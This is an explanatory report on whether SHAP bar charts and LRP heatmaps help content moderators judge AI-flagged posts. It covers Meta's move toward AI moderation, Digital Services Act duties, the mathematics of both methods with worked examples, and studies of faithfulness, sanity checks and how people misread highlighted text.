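# Do SHAP plots and LRP heatmaps help content moderators understand and act on AI decisions?

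## What moderators decide and what SHAP plots and LRP heatmaps show them

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against the platform's rules and the law, and acting on those that break them. Large platforms have far more posts than people can read, so software checks them first. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort posts into categories, gives each post a score, and posts with high enough scores are flagged as probable violations. A human moderator then reviews some of the flagged posts and decides whether they break a rule and what to do about them.

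A flag may give a moderator only the name of a rule and a score such as 0.90. The moderator cannot tell from these whether the classifier reacted to a slur, to someone quoting a slur to complain about it, or to an innocent word that appeared in many hateful training examples. Researchers have therefore proposed showing moderators which parts of a post drove the flag, and two methods recur in these proposals. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide a classifier's score among the words of a post, and designers often draw the result as a bar chart. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from a neural network's output through its layers to give each input word or pixel a number. Its results usually appear as a heatmap (or "saliency map", which means the same thing here), which shows the post with each part coloured by its number.

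### The moderator's decision

When a hate-speech classifier flags a post such as "Immigrants are parasites", the post goes into a moderator's queue. The moderator can keep it up, remove it, penalise the account, or escalate the case to a colleague with more time, better knowledge of the language or some legal training. Penalties include showing the post to fewer people, stopping payments to its author, and suspending the account for a week or permanently. If the author appeals, the person handling the appeal decides whether to uphold or reverse the earlier decision.

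This post is easy to judge, but "My landlord called immigrants parasites, so I moved out" contains the same two loaded words and attacks nobody. A post breaks a rule against dehumanising comparisons only if it mentions a group the rule protects, contains a comparison of the forbidden kind, and its author applies that comparison to the group in earnest, rather than reporting or mocking it. Most of the difficulty is in judging the last condition, which depends least on any single word.

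Contractors have done much of this work. For years Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used software to detect spam and abuse and paid people from companies such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Tech Portal reports that there are tens of thousands of these contractors, in countries including the United States, India, Spain and the Philippines.

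That workforce is shrinking. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside vendors. The AI systems would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the "most complex, high‑impact decisions", such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

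The Financial Times later reported figures for this shift. According to The Decoder's account, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) have taken over roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta wants to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. The heise online summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, gives the same two proportions. The Decoder dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, while heise online reports only that it has already happened.

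Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well its newer moderation systems work. Meta has told several outlets that they make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more actual violations. Meta ran those tests itself, and the results are averages, which could look good even if the systems did badly on rare and difficult cases. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) retells what employees told the Guardian in November 2026. They said that some teams have two thirds or half of the staff they used to have, that the systems miss nuance (particularly outside English) and take down posts that should stay up, and that users have a harder time getting such mistakes fixed. Meta is cutting these employees' colleagues' jobs, so their account should be discounted somewhat. But the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews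 Meta's moderation decisions, describes a similar weakness in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, even though it is much more favourable to the project. It credits the new models with wider reach and with sparing reviewers some of the worst material, but warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

A moderator learns little from a heatmap that marks an obvious slur in red, and posts with obvious slurs are the most likely to leave the human queue altogether. If Meta's plan holds, the posts left for people will disproportionately be ones like the landlord post, so a heatmap is worth showing to moderators only if it helps them with those.

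### What European law asks of human staff

Article 20 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, requires online platforms to run an internal complaint system and to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", not by automated means alone. The Act has applied generally since 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* page. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes or hides their post, cuts off their payments or suspends their account. People who reported a post can also contest the platform's decision on their report. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Most micro and small companies are exempt.

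So the duty applies to the complaint, not to the original removal. Article 20 also doesn't regulate what the qualified staff see on their screens, so it doesn't require platforms to show moderators heatmaps. But a supervisor who simply accepts the model's output adds little supervision, which gives platforms a reason to care whether a display makes staff more critical or less.

Article 17 also requires a platform that restricts a post to give the author a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts the platform relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and why the post falls under that ground. Colouring the word "parasites" can show that it raised a score, but somebody still has to explain how the word brings the post under the rule.

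### SHAP: dividing a score among words

SHAP and LRP are both feature attribution methods, which give each word, pixel or other input a number for its share in one output of a model. That share is hard to define because a classifier's response to one word usually depends on the others. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) addressed this problem with the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each feature as a player and the prediction as the payout.

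Write $F$ for the set of words in the post and $f(S)$ for the score the classifier gives when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is how much the score rises when word $i$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when word $i$ is added, across every possible order of putting the words back into an empty post one at a time.

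Suppose an invented classifier, A, scores the post "Immigrants are parasites". It gives 0.10 with no words, 0.20 with "immigrants" alone, 0.50 with "parasites" alone, and 0.90 with both. The word "are" never changes the score. The three words can be ordered in six ways, and "immigrants" comes before "parasites" in three of them. In those three, adding "immigrants" raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, a gain of 0.10. In the other three, "parasites" is already there, and adding "immigrants" raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. The average gain, 0.25, is the SHAP value of "immigrants". For "parasites", the gains are 0.40 (from 0.10 to 0.50) and 0.70 (from 0.20 to 0.90), so its value is 0.55. "Are" gets 0. The values sum to 0.80, the difference between the scores for the empty post (0.10) and the full post (0.90).

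The starting value and the SHAP values add up to the model's output by design. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and pair it with two others. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's value must not go down. Among attributions that consist of a starting value plus one number per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties, which is a large part of SHAP's appeal.

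Alone, "immigrants" adds 0.10 and "parasites" adds 0.40, but together they add 0.80. The extra 0.30 appears only when the post has both words, because classifier A reacts to a group and an insult in the same post. The Shapley formula splits this 0.30 equally, so the plot shows 0.25 (0.10 + 0.15) for "immigrants" and 0.55 (0.40 + 0.15) for "parasites", and nobody can recover the 0.30 from those two values.

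A second invented classifier, Classifier B, illustrates the loss. It starts at 0.10 and simply adds 0.25 for "immigrants" and 0.55 for "parasites".

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "immigrants" only | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "parasites" only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Classifiers A and B produce the same SHAP plot for "Immigrants are parasites." If the platform flags anything that scores above 0.60, and "ticks" has no effect on either classifier, B flags "Ticks are parasites" and A doesn't. A moderator couldn't tell from the SHAP plot for the first post whether the second would be flagged.

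The plot also can't show that the insult is *aimed at* the group, because it has one bar per word and none for relations between words. If classifier A checks only for the two words, it also gives 0.90 to the post about the landlord, and the same two bars appear. The plot could still be useful here, because "landlord", "called" and "moved" would have bars of zero length. A sharp moderator who thought to look for missing bars could conclude that the classifier had used none of the signs that the author was quoting someone else. A designer could also make the 0.30 visible again by giving each pair of words its own number, but a post of 20 words has 190 pairs.

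Most classifiers can't process a post with missing words, so computing SHAP values requires a definition of the output "when only the words in $S$ are present". Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the words in $S$, with the other words unknown. Their starting point, the base value, is therefore the model's average output, not its score for a blank post. The expected output given $S$ is hard to compute, and a common shortcut treats features as independent, which words in a sentence aren't. A 30-word post also has over a billion subsets of words, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Two programs can return somewhat different SHAP values for the same post. The uniqueness theorem doesn't prevent this, because it determines how to divide the score only once someone has decided what a post with missing words would score.

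### LRP: sending relevance back through a network

SHAP can explain a model by testing how its outputs change when its inputs are altered, but LRP requires access to the model's internal workings. A platform that rents a model from another company and receives only its outputs can therefore estimate SHAP values by running many queries, but it can't run LRP. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, hoping it would let people verify a system's reasoning and give "additional information to the human expert".

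A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron takes the activations (the output values) of neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. LRP takes the final score, calls it relevance, and hands it back down layer by layer. The governing principle is conservation: whatever relevance a neuron receives from above, it must pass on in full to the neurons below. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this with electric current, which splits at every junction without any of it getting lost. It follows that the scores of all the pixels or words add up to the output:

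$$\sum_i R_i=\dots=\sum_j R_j=\dots=f(x).$$

Conservation fixes the total and leaves open who gets how much. The basic rule, which *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) calls LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_{k} w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight between it and the upper neuron $j$, and $R_j$ the relevance that $j$ has to give away. (The sum over $k$ runs over all the inputs of $j$.)

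Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 to distribute between two inputs. Both activations are 1 and the weights are 3 and −1, so the contributions are 3 and −1, which sum to 2. The first input receives 3/2 of the relevance, which is 3, and the second receives −1/2 of it, which is −1.

Another widely used rule, the alpha-beta rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{k}(a_{k} w_{kj})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{k}(a_{k} w_{kj})^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

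The plus sign replaces negative contributions with zero, and the minus sign replaces positive ones with zero. The condition $\alpha-\beta=1$ ensures conservation. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the first input of the toy neuron gets 2 × 2 = 4 because it is the only positive contributor, and the second gets −1 × 2 = −2 because it is the only negative one. Another popular setting, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, ignores negative contributions.

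| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The basic rule and the alpha-beta rule give different pictures of the same network and output, with the evidence against the classification twice as strong in one as in the other. Under the last setting in the table, that evidence disappears. For a neuron this simple, there's a decent argument that the basic rule is right, because 3 and −1 are the amounts that the inputs add to the total. That argument is much harder to make for deep networks, which stack thousands of such neurons with non-linear steps in between. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists several LRP rules that all obey conservation but differ, among other things, in how sparse the result is and how much negative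 evidence it contains.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the weight of −1 is changed to −2.9 and the relevance stays at 2, the contributions sum to only 0.1, and the rule assigns 60 to one input and −58 to the other. A variant called the epsilon rule reduces this instability by adding a small term to the denominator, but the scores then no longer add up exactly. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the epsilon rule for the last part of its network and an alpha-beta rule for layers further down, so each heatmap comes from more than one rule. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reports that $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ produces "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", and describes $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ as an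 alternative. It is reasonable to want heatmaps that look good, but their appearance is not evidence that they match the network.

SHAP and LRP can disagree on the toy neuron too. Lundberg and Lee, citing Shrikumar and colleagues, treat LRP as a method that compares each activation with zero, whereas SHAP uses the average as its baseline. If both inputs are usually around 0.5, the SHAP values of the toy neuron are 1.5 and −0.5, because the average case already accounts for half of each contribution. Neither result is wrong, since LRP divides up the whole output while SHAP divides up its difference from a typical output. But a moderator who sees only coloured words can't tell which of these the colours represent.

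### From numbers to bars, colours and highlighted text

The designer of a moderation tool has to turn the scores into a display. With few inputs, a pie chart or histogram is enough, as Montavon and colleagues point out. Most SHAP plots are similarly simple charts. For "Immigrants are parasites", a plot might start at 0.10, add a bar of 0.25 for "immigrants" and a bar of 0.55 for "parasites", and end at 0.90. With thousands of inputs, the designer has to group them. A colour image has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so designers usually add up their relevance scores and colour the pixel by the total. Text needs a similar step because a neural network takes in each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied LRP to text classifiers, where a score can show that an input counts for a category, counts against it, or hardly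 matters. Colouring the words by these scores turns the post into highlighted text.

A heatmap's colours also depend on how the scores are scaled. The tissue study scaled its scores to the range from −1 to 1 and used red for evidence in favour of a category and blue for evidence against. Suppose a moderation tool does the same by dividing every score by the largest one in the post. "Parasites" then gets full red and "immigrants" a little under half. But a harmless post in which two words contributed 0.055 and 0.025 would get the same two shades, even though the classifier's response was weak, because the scaling keeps only the proportions between scores. The choice of LRP rule affects the colours too. On the toy neuron, the second input is one third blue under the basic rule, half blue under alpha-beta with $\alpha=2$, and colourless with $\alpha=1$.

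Cut-offs do even more damage. To reduce clutter, a designer may highlight only words with a value above, say, 0.30. In the running example, this highlights "parasites" but not "immigrants", the word that makes the post an attack on people.

Some heatmaps come from sensitivity analysis, a technique older than SHAP and LRP that colours each input by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in it. These heatmaps may look like LRP heatmaps on screen, but they mean something different. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cars, where sensitivity analysis shows what would make an image more or less of a car, while a decomposition like LRP shows what makes it a car. The common version of sensitivity analysis squares the slopes, which gives the toy neuron's inputs 9 and 1. Both are positive, so the input that counted *against* the output gets a paler shade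 of the same colour as the input that counted for it.

People may also misread the colours. In a SHAP or LRP display that uses red and blue as above, red marks an input that raised the score. In a sensitivity heatmap, it shows only that changing the input would change the score. Someone who sees "immigrants" in pale red could easily think that the tool has labelled the word offensive, or that the moderator should consider it offensive. How often people misread displays this way is a question for experiments.

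### Three claims about a display, and three ways to test them

A paper's conclusion that heatmaps help moderators may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One claim is that the display is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes, regardless of how a reader interprets it. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. If a classifier flags a post because of a misspelt place name, a faithful heatmap will highlight the place name and look absurd, while an unfaithful one that highlights the nearest insult will look convincing. A sensible-looking heatmap is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, separates the need for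 explanations to be useful to people from the need for them to be faithful, and describes finding a good measure of faithfulness as very challenging for methods that score input features, as SHAP and LRP do.

Another claim is that seeing the display helps the reader understand the model. A good test is forward prediction, in which people see some of a model's outputs with their explanations and then predict its output for a new input. The ticks example is a forward-prediction question, and the reader can't answer it even from a perfectly faithful SHAP plot, so a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee understanding.

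For a platform and its users, the most important claim is that these displays help moderators make better decisions, with fewer wrongful removals, fewer missed violations and perhaps less time spent per post. Understanding the classifier may or may not contribute to that. A moderator who knows how classifier A works can still be unsure whether a joke about landlords and immigrants breaks the rules, because the answer depends on the joke, not the classifier. A display might also improve decisions without being faithful to the model or teaching moderators anything about it. In a 600-word post, for example, highlighting the one threatening sentence would save time even if the classifier had reacted to something else.

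Studies of decisions often report agreement, the share of cases in which people accept the suggested label, whether it is right or wrong. Agreement is a poor measure of decision quality. If 80 of 100 flagged posts break a rule, a moderator who accepts every flag has 100 percent agreement and is right 80 times. A colleague who accepts 75 of the 80 correct flags and rejects 15 of the 20 mistaken ones has 80 percent agreement but is right 90 times. A display that led the colleague to accept every flag would raise agreement by 20 points and result in ten fewer correct decisions. Accepting the model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and a study can detect it only if it includes cases where the model is wrong and counts them separately.

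Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out the standard scheme for sorting evaluations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They start from the principle that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution, and they distinguish three levels of evaluation.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving people. Tests of faithfulness are of this kind. This approach requires few resources and, according to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), is most appropriate for early feasibility studies. Its results cannot show that a moderator understood an explanation.

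Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, lists forward prediction, forced choices between two explanations, and counterfactual simulation, where people work out what would have to change in the input for the output to change. The participants needn't be the eventual users. In research on moderation they are often students, volunteers or crowd workers who act as moderators for an hour. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) gives the main reason for using such proxies, which is that members of the target group are hard to find. Researchers then have to infer from volunteers to professionals, and from an invented task to a real queue. How safe that inference is depends on the outcome being measured. If volunteers can't make sense of a bar chart after ten minutes of instruction, professionals may well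 struggle too, at least at first. It's much less clear that a gain in volunteers' accuracy would carry over to people who know the policy by heart and have seen a hundred thousand posts.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* gives the example of a medical system: doctors would make diagnoses with its help, and the researchers would compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. To find out what a heatmap contributes, researchers need to compare moderators who see it with moderators who see the same flag without a heatmap. If the baseline group sees no flag at all, any improvement could come from the flag. *Explain To Decide* mentions a more demanding standard, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the task. For moderation, that might be a short note from an experienced colleague, or highlights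 with labels from the policy.

Evaluations of this last kind take a lot of time and apply only to the task tested, and according to the survey of language-model explanations, researchers in its field rarely carry them out. Moderation is also hard to study because platforms control the queues and employ the moderators, directly or through contractors, and because the material can distress participants. Decisions are hard to score because the right answer is often disputed, especially for the ambiguous posts that people will still handle once software handles the rest.

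## Heatmaps judged by looking at them

Because moderators are hard to study, researchers who explain harmful-content classifiers often evaluate heatmaps without them. The researchers judge for themselves whether the highlighted words make sense, and may also compute a few measures that need no participants. This can reveal a good deal about a classifier, but it is much weaker evidence that a moderator could use the heatmap.

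### Two papers without moderators

Risch, Ruff and Krestel (2020), in *Explaining Offensive Language Detection*, compared ways of explaining toxic-comment classifiers, using more than 220,000 comments from English Wikipedia discussion pages. They trained a naive Bayes classifier (a simple statistical model based on word frequencies), a support vector machine (SVM), and two versions of an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order. One LSTM had an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight that can also serve as an explanation. For the SVM and the plain LSTM, they made heatmaps with LRP and with LIME, a method that removes various combinations of words from a comment and fits a simple model to the classifier's resulting outputs.

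Their main example is a comment containing "fool" and "ignorant". The LSTM with attention classified it as toxic, and its heatmap marked only those two words, which they say fits the explanation a person would give. The SVM's heatmaps marked both words and a harmless "killed", but the SVM classified the comment as non-toxic. Someone who saw only those heatmaps would probably have guessed that the SVM had classified the comment as toxic.

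Risch and colleagues also wanted a more objective check than looking at heatmaps, so they ran a deletion test. They removed the highest-scoring words from each comment one by one and recorded how the classifier's output changed. If a heatmap has identified the words that matter to the classifier, the decision should soon change. For every classifier, deleting four words was enough to change the label to non-toxic for more than 80 percent of the comments it had correctly labelled toxic.

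This result is less informative than it sounds. Classifier A, the invented example from the previous section, gives "Immigrants are parasites" a score of 0.90, on a platform that flags anything above 0.60. Deleting "parasites" lowers the score to 0.20, and deleting "immigrants" lowers it to 0.50. Either deletion removes the flag, so a heatmap that ranks "immigrants" first passes the test as easily as one that ranks "parasites" first. Risch and colleagues infer from the test that all their classifiers pick up swear words, so a program that highlighted swear words from a list, without using any classifier, would probably do well too. Their plot has no curve for such a list, or for words deleted at random. They point out that the test may favour LIME, which also works by removing words.

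Their other measure is the explanatory power index. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. They multiplied each word's vector by its relevance score, added the results to get one vector per comment, and checked how often a comment's nearest neighbours had the same predicted label. For the plain LSTM, the index was 99.67 percent with LRP and 99.48 percent with LIME, compared with 84.74 percent for unweighted word vectors. They also plotted the comments in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together. The toxic and non-toxic comments formed two clearly separate groups.

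Some of this separation may come from the overall size of the LRP scores. These scores add up to the classifier's output, and Risch and colleagues report that the LSTM's explanations of non-toxic comments had much smaller scores overall. Unless they rescaled the vectors, which they don't mention doing, toxic comments would tend to have longer vectors than non-toxic ones. The dots could then separate well even if the heatmaps highlighted the wrong words.

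Risch and colleagues claim fairly little about moderators. They argue that moderators should be able to give reasons for removing a comment, so that users can understand the rules and hold moderators to account. They also argue that people will trust automatic tools only if someone can explain the tools' decisions convincingly. They concede that their evaluation "has no target user group", which makes it hard to rate the explanations.

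In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) make stronger claims on weaker evidence. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to detect toxicity in news-site comments and tested it on 4,000 of them. Its accuracy was 94 percent, but only 316 of the test comments were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have reached 92 percent. RoBERTa flagged 314 comments, of which 118 (38 percent) were not toxic.

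They then explained individual predictions with SHAP and with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up how steeply the output responds to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one. They report that SHAP concentrates on explicit words such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spreads credit over more of the comment. Their printed examples can't establish this difference, though it may well be real, because they never show both methods on the same comment. The SHAP plots explain one correct flag and one mistaken flag. The Integrated Gradients scores are for a comment that the classifier correctly didn't flag, where the top words include "away", "war" and "to". Any method could concentrate on a blatant insult when a comment contains one, so the difference could come from the comments.

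Dhara and Sheth conclude that explanations "may aid human-in-the-loop moderation", partly by exposing the model's uncertainty, and that people find the diffuse scores of Integrated Gradients harder to interpret. But no moderators or other participants took part, and they chose case studies over measures of faithfulness, which they list as a limitation. The claim about uncertainty is also doubtful, because an attribution divides up a score without showing how likely the score is to be wrong.

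### From "it looks right" to "moderators can use it"

To get from a sensible-looking picture to a useful tool, an argument would have to go roughly like this:

1. The printed heatmaps are typical of the ones moderators would see.
2. The highlighted words look like good reasons for the decision, so they are the words the classifier used.
3. Moderators who see the colours will understand which words the classifier used.
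4. Moderators who understand this will make better decisions.

The printed examples may not be typical, because authors choose them. Authors also know the correct label and how the method works, and both affect what they see. Dhara and Sheth's example of a mistaken flag is a sarcastic comment about how much "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". If a heatmap of it showed "deplorable" in red, a reader who knows that the flag is a mistake will see a classifier giving too much weight to one word. The same reader could see a classifier that has detected the sneer if told that the flag is correct. Moderators don't have this information when they read a heatmap, because their job is to decide whether the flag is correct.

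Understanding a heatmap is least likely to improve moderators' decisions on posts whose meaning depends on context. Risch and colleagues show a short toxic comment with no swear words or other words that are toxic by themselves, which only the plain LSTM classified correctly. They conclude that explanations that score single words fail in such cases. These cases are also the most likely to be left to human moderators.

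The other two steps, from plausible to faithful and from the colours to the reader's understanding, have each had experiments of their own.

### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests for image classifiers based on this idea.

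In one test, they took a network trained to recognise objects and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down in 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. In the other test, they trained the smaller networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 percent of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

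Plain gradient heatmaps, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients to produce sharper heatmaps, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a classifier. A viewer could easily mistake such a heatmap of a bird for evidence that the network's output depended on the bird.

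With Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, the ranking of pixels by their positive and negative scores lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the outline of the bird stayed visible for several more stages. These methods multiply the slope at each pixel by the pixel's value. A black background pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the slope, and the shape of a white digit remains visible even if the slopes are random.

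This matters for LRP because its epsilon rule gives the same result as gradient times input in a common type of network, provided the network has no constant terms. Adebayo and colleagues mention this equivalence, but they didn't test LRP itself, SHAP, or text. Their experiments show that people can't tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it, at least with images, but don't establish that heatmaps of flagged posts are unfaithful.

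Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A digit is the only object in its picture, so heatmaps for a trained network and a random one might both highlight it with any method. They built tasks in which they knew what a correct heatmap should highlight. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. They still accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they argue that the test may be too weak to show which method is better, since plain gradients also passed.

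Researchers still use both tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes them as ways to evaluate heatmaps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising a new image classifier's weights changed its heatmaps considerably, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result doesn't justify that inference, because heatmaps can change with the weights without explaining anything about the model. For example, a program that coloured pixels at random, using the weights as the seed, would produce a completely different heatmap whenever the weights changed.

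### How people read coloured words

A faithful heatmap can still mislead people who misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, with 50 crowd workers and 150 short sentences from online reviews. The shade of red behind each word supposedly showed its importance to a model that judged whether the reviews were positive or negative. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

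The shades were in fact random. This was sensible because it removed any systematic connection between a word's colour and its length or meaning. If longer words got higher ratings at the same shade, the difference had to come from the readers.

Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people mostly read the heatmaps as intended. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, and they were lower in longer sentences. They rose slowly during the experiment and were still rising after 150 sentences. A word's rating depended on how its shade ranked against the others in the sentence, as well as on the shade itself. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, which suggests that participants partly answered a different question, namely how important *they* thought the word was. One participant gave a red full stop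 only a 3 because they didn't see why it would matter.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then in English with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The first study also found an effect of emotional meaning, but the German study didn't examine it and the third found no significant effect, so it needs more evidence. This effect would be the most worrying for moderation, because a moderator might overestimate how much a slur contributed to a flag, whatever colour the heatmap gave it.

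In the third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried other displays. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, presumably because a long word no longer gets a larger patch of colour, but most of the other distortions remained. The word-length result is a small point in favour of drawing SHAP values as bars. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected misreadings removed the drift over time but introduced a new distortion related to word length.

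None of the participants were moderators, and they rated words in harmless reviews without making any decisions. Professional moderators would get more practice with the display, which might help, but they also have firmer opinions about which words matter, and those opinions might not help.

### Two methods, two pictures

Risch and colleagues found that LRP and LIME produced almost identical heatmaps for the SVM. For the more complex LSTM, they differed considerably, for example in how much weight they gave to "ignorant". Yet their scores on the explanatory power index differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the index gives a designer hardly any reason to choose one over the other.

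*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures such disagreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two methods rank the words of a post in the same order, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Attention weights and gradient times input had a tau of about 0.45, and Integrated Gradients agreed with each of them at 0.25 to 0.30. LIME's rankings were almost unrelated to those of the other three, with values near zero or slightly below. This may be partly because LIME scores whole words, while the other methods score fragments of words. Even with a tau of 0.45, two heatmaps can easily put different words at the top.

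Neither study compared SHAP with LRP, so how often they would disagree on real posts is unknown. When methods do disagree, looking at the heatmaps is a bad way to choose between them, because a designer who picks the better-looking one is selecting for plausibility. Moderators would then see one explanation of the flag, with no sign that another reputable method would have highlighted something else.

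### SHAP as an audit tool

Looking at attributions works much better when the aim is to find out what is wrong with a classifier. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (a sister company of Google) that score text for hate speech and similar violations. They could only send in text and receive scores, which is enough for SHAP. They computed SHAP values for sentences the services had misclassified and averaged the values over groups of similar words, which took more than a million queries.

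Words for groups of people, such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim", were among the largest contributors to false positives. For Google's service, they made up 26 of the top 50. This result alone doesn't prove a bias, because Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP only on errors, and the same words might contribute just as much to correct decisions. But they also ran a test that didn't depend on SHAP, using nearly 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they mentioned a marginalised group or a dominant one. Hate scores were higher for most marginalised groups, by an average of 0.24 for "gay".

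In the second test, Hartmann and colleagues expected swapping in the word "Muslim" to have a large effect, because Google's service often wrongly flagged text about Muslims, but they didn't find one. They suspect that other words in those sentences caused the wrong flags. Without the swaps, they could easily have concluded that the word "Muslim" was the cause.

Two members of the team also read SHAP plots for a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and assigned each error a cause, such as a neutral mention of a group or a reclaimed slur. They wrote a list of possible causes, coded one batch together, then coded another separately and discussed their disagreements. On the next batch, their agreement was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives, on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures exclude sentences that either coder marked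 "unsure". In the final results, 9 to 18 percent of the codes were "unsure", depending on the service and the type of error. Some of this uncertainty was about whether a sentence was hateful, not about how to read the plot. Still, the coders had designed the audit and had dataset labels that marked each decision as a mistake, which moderators would not have.

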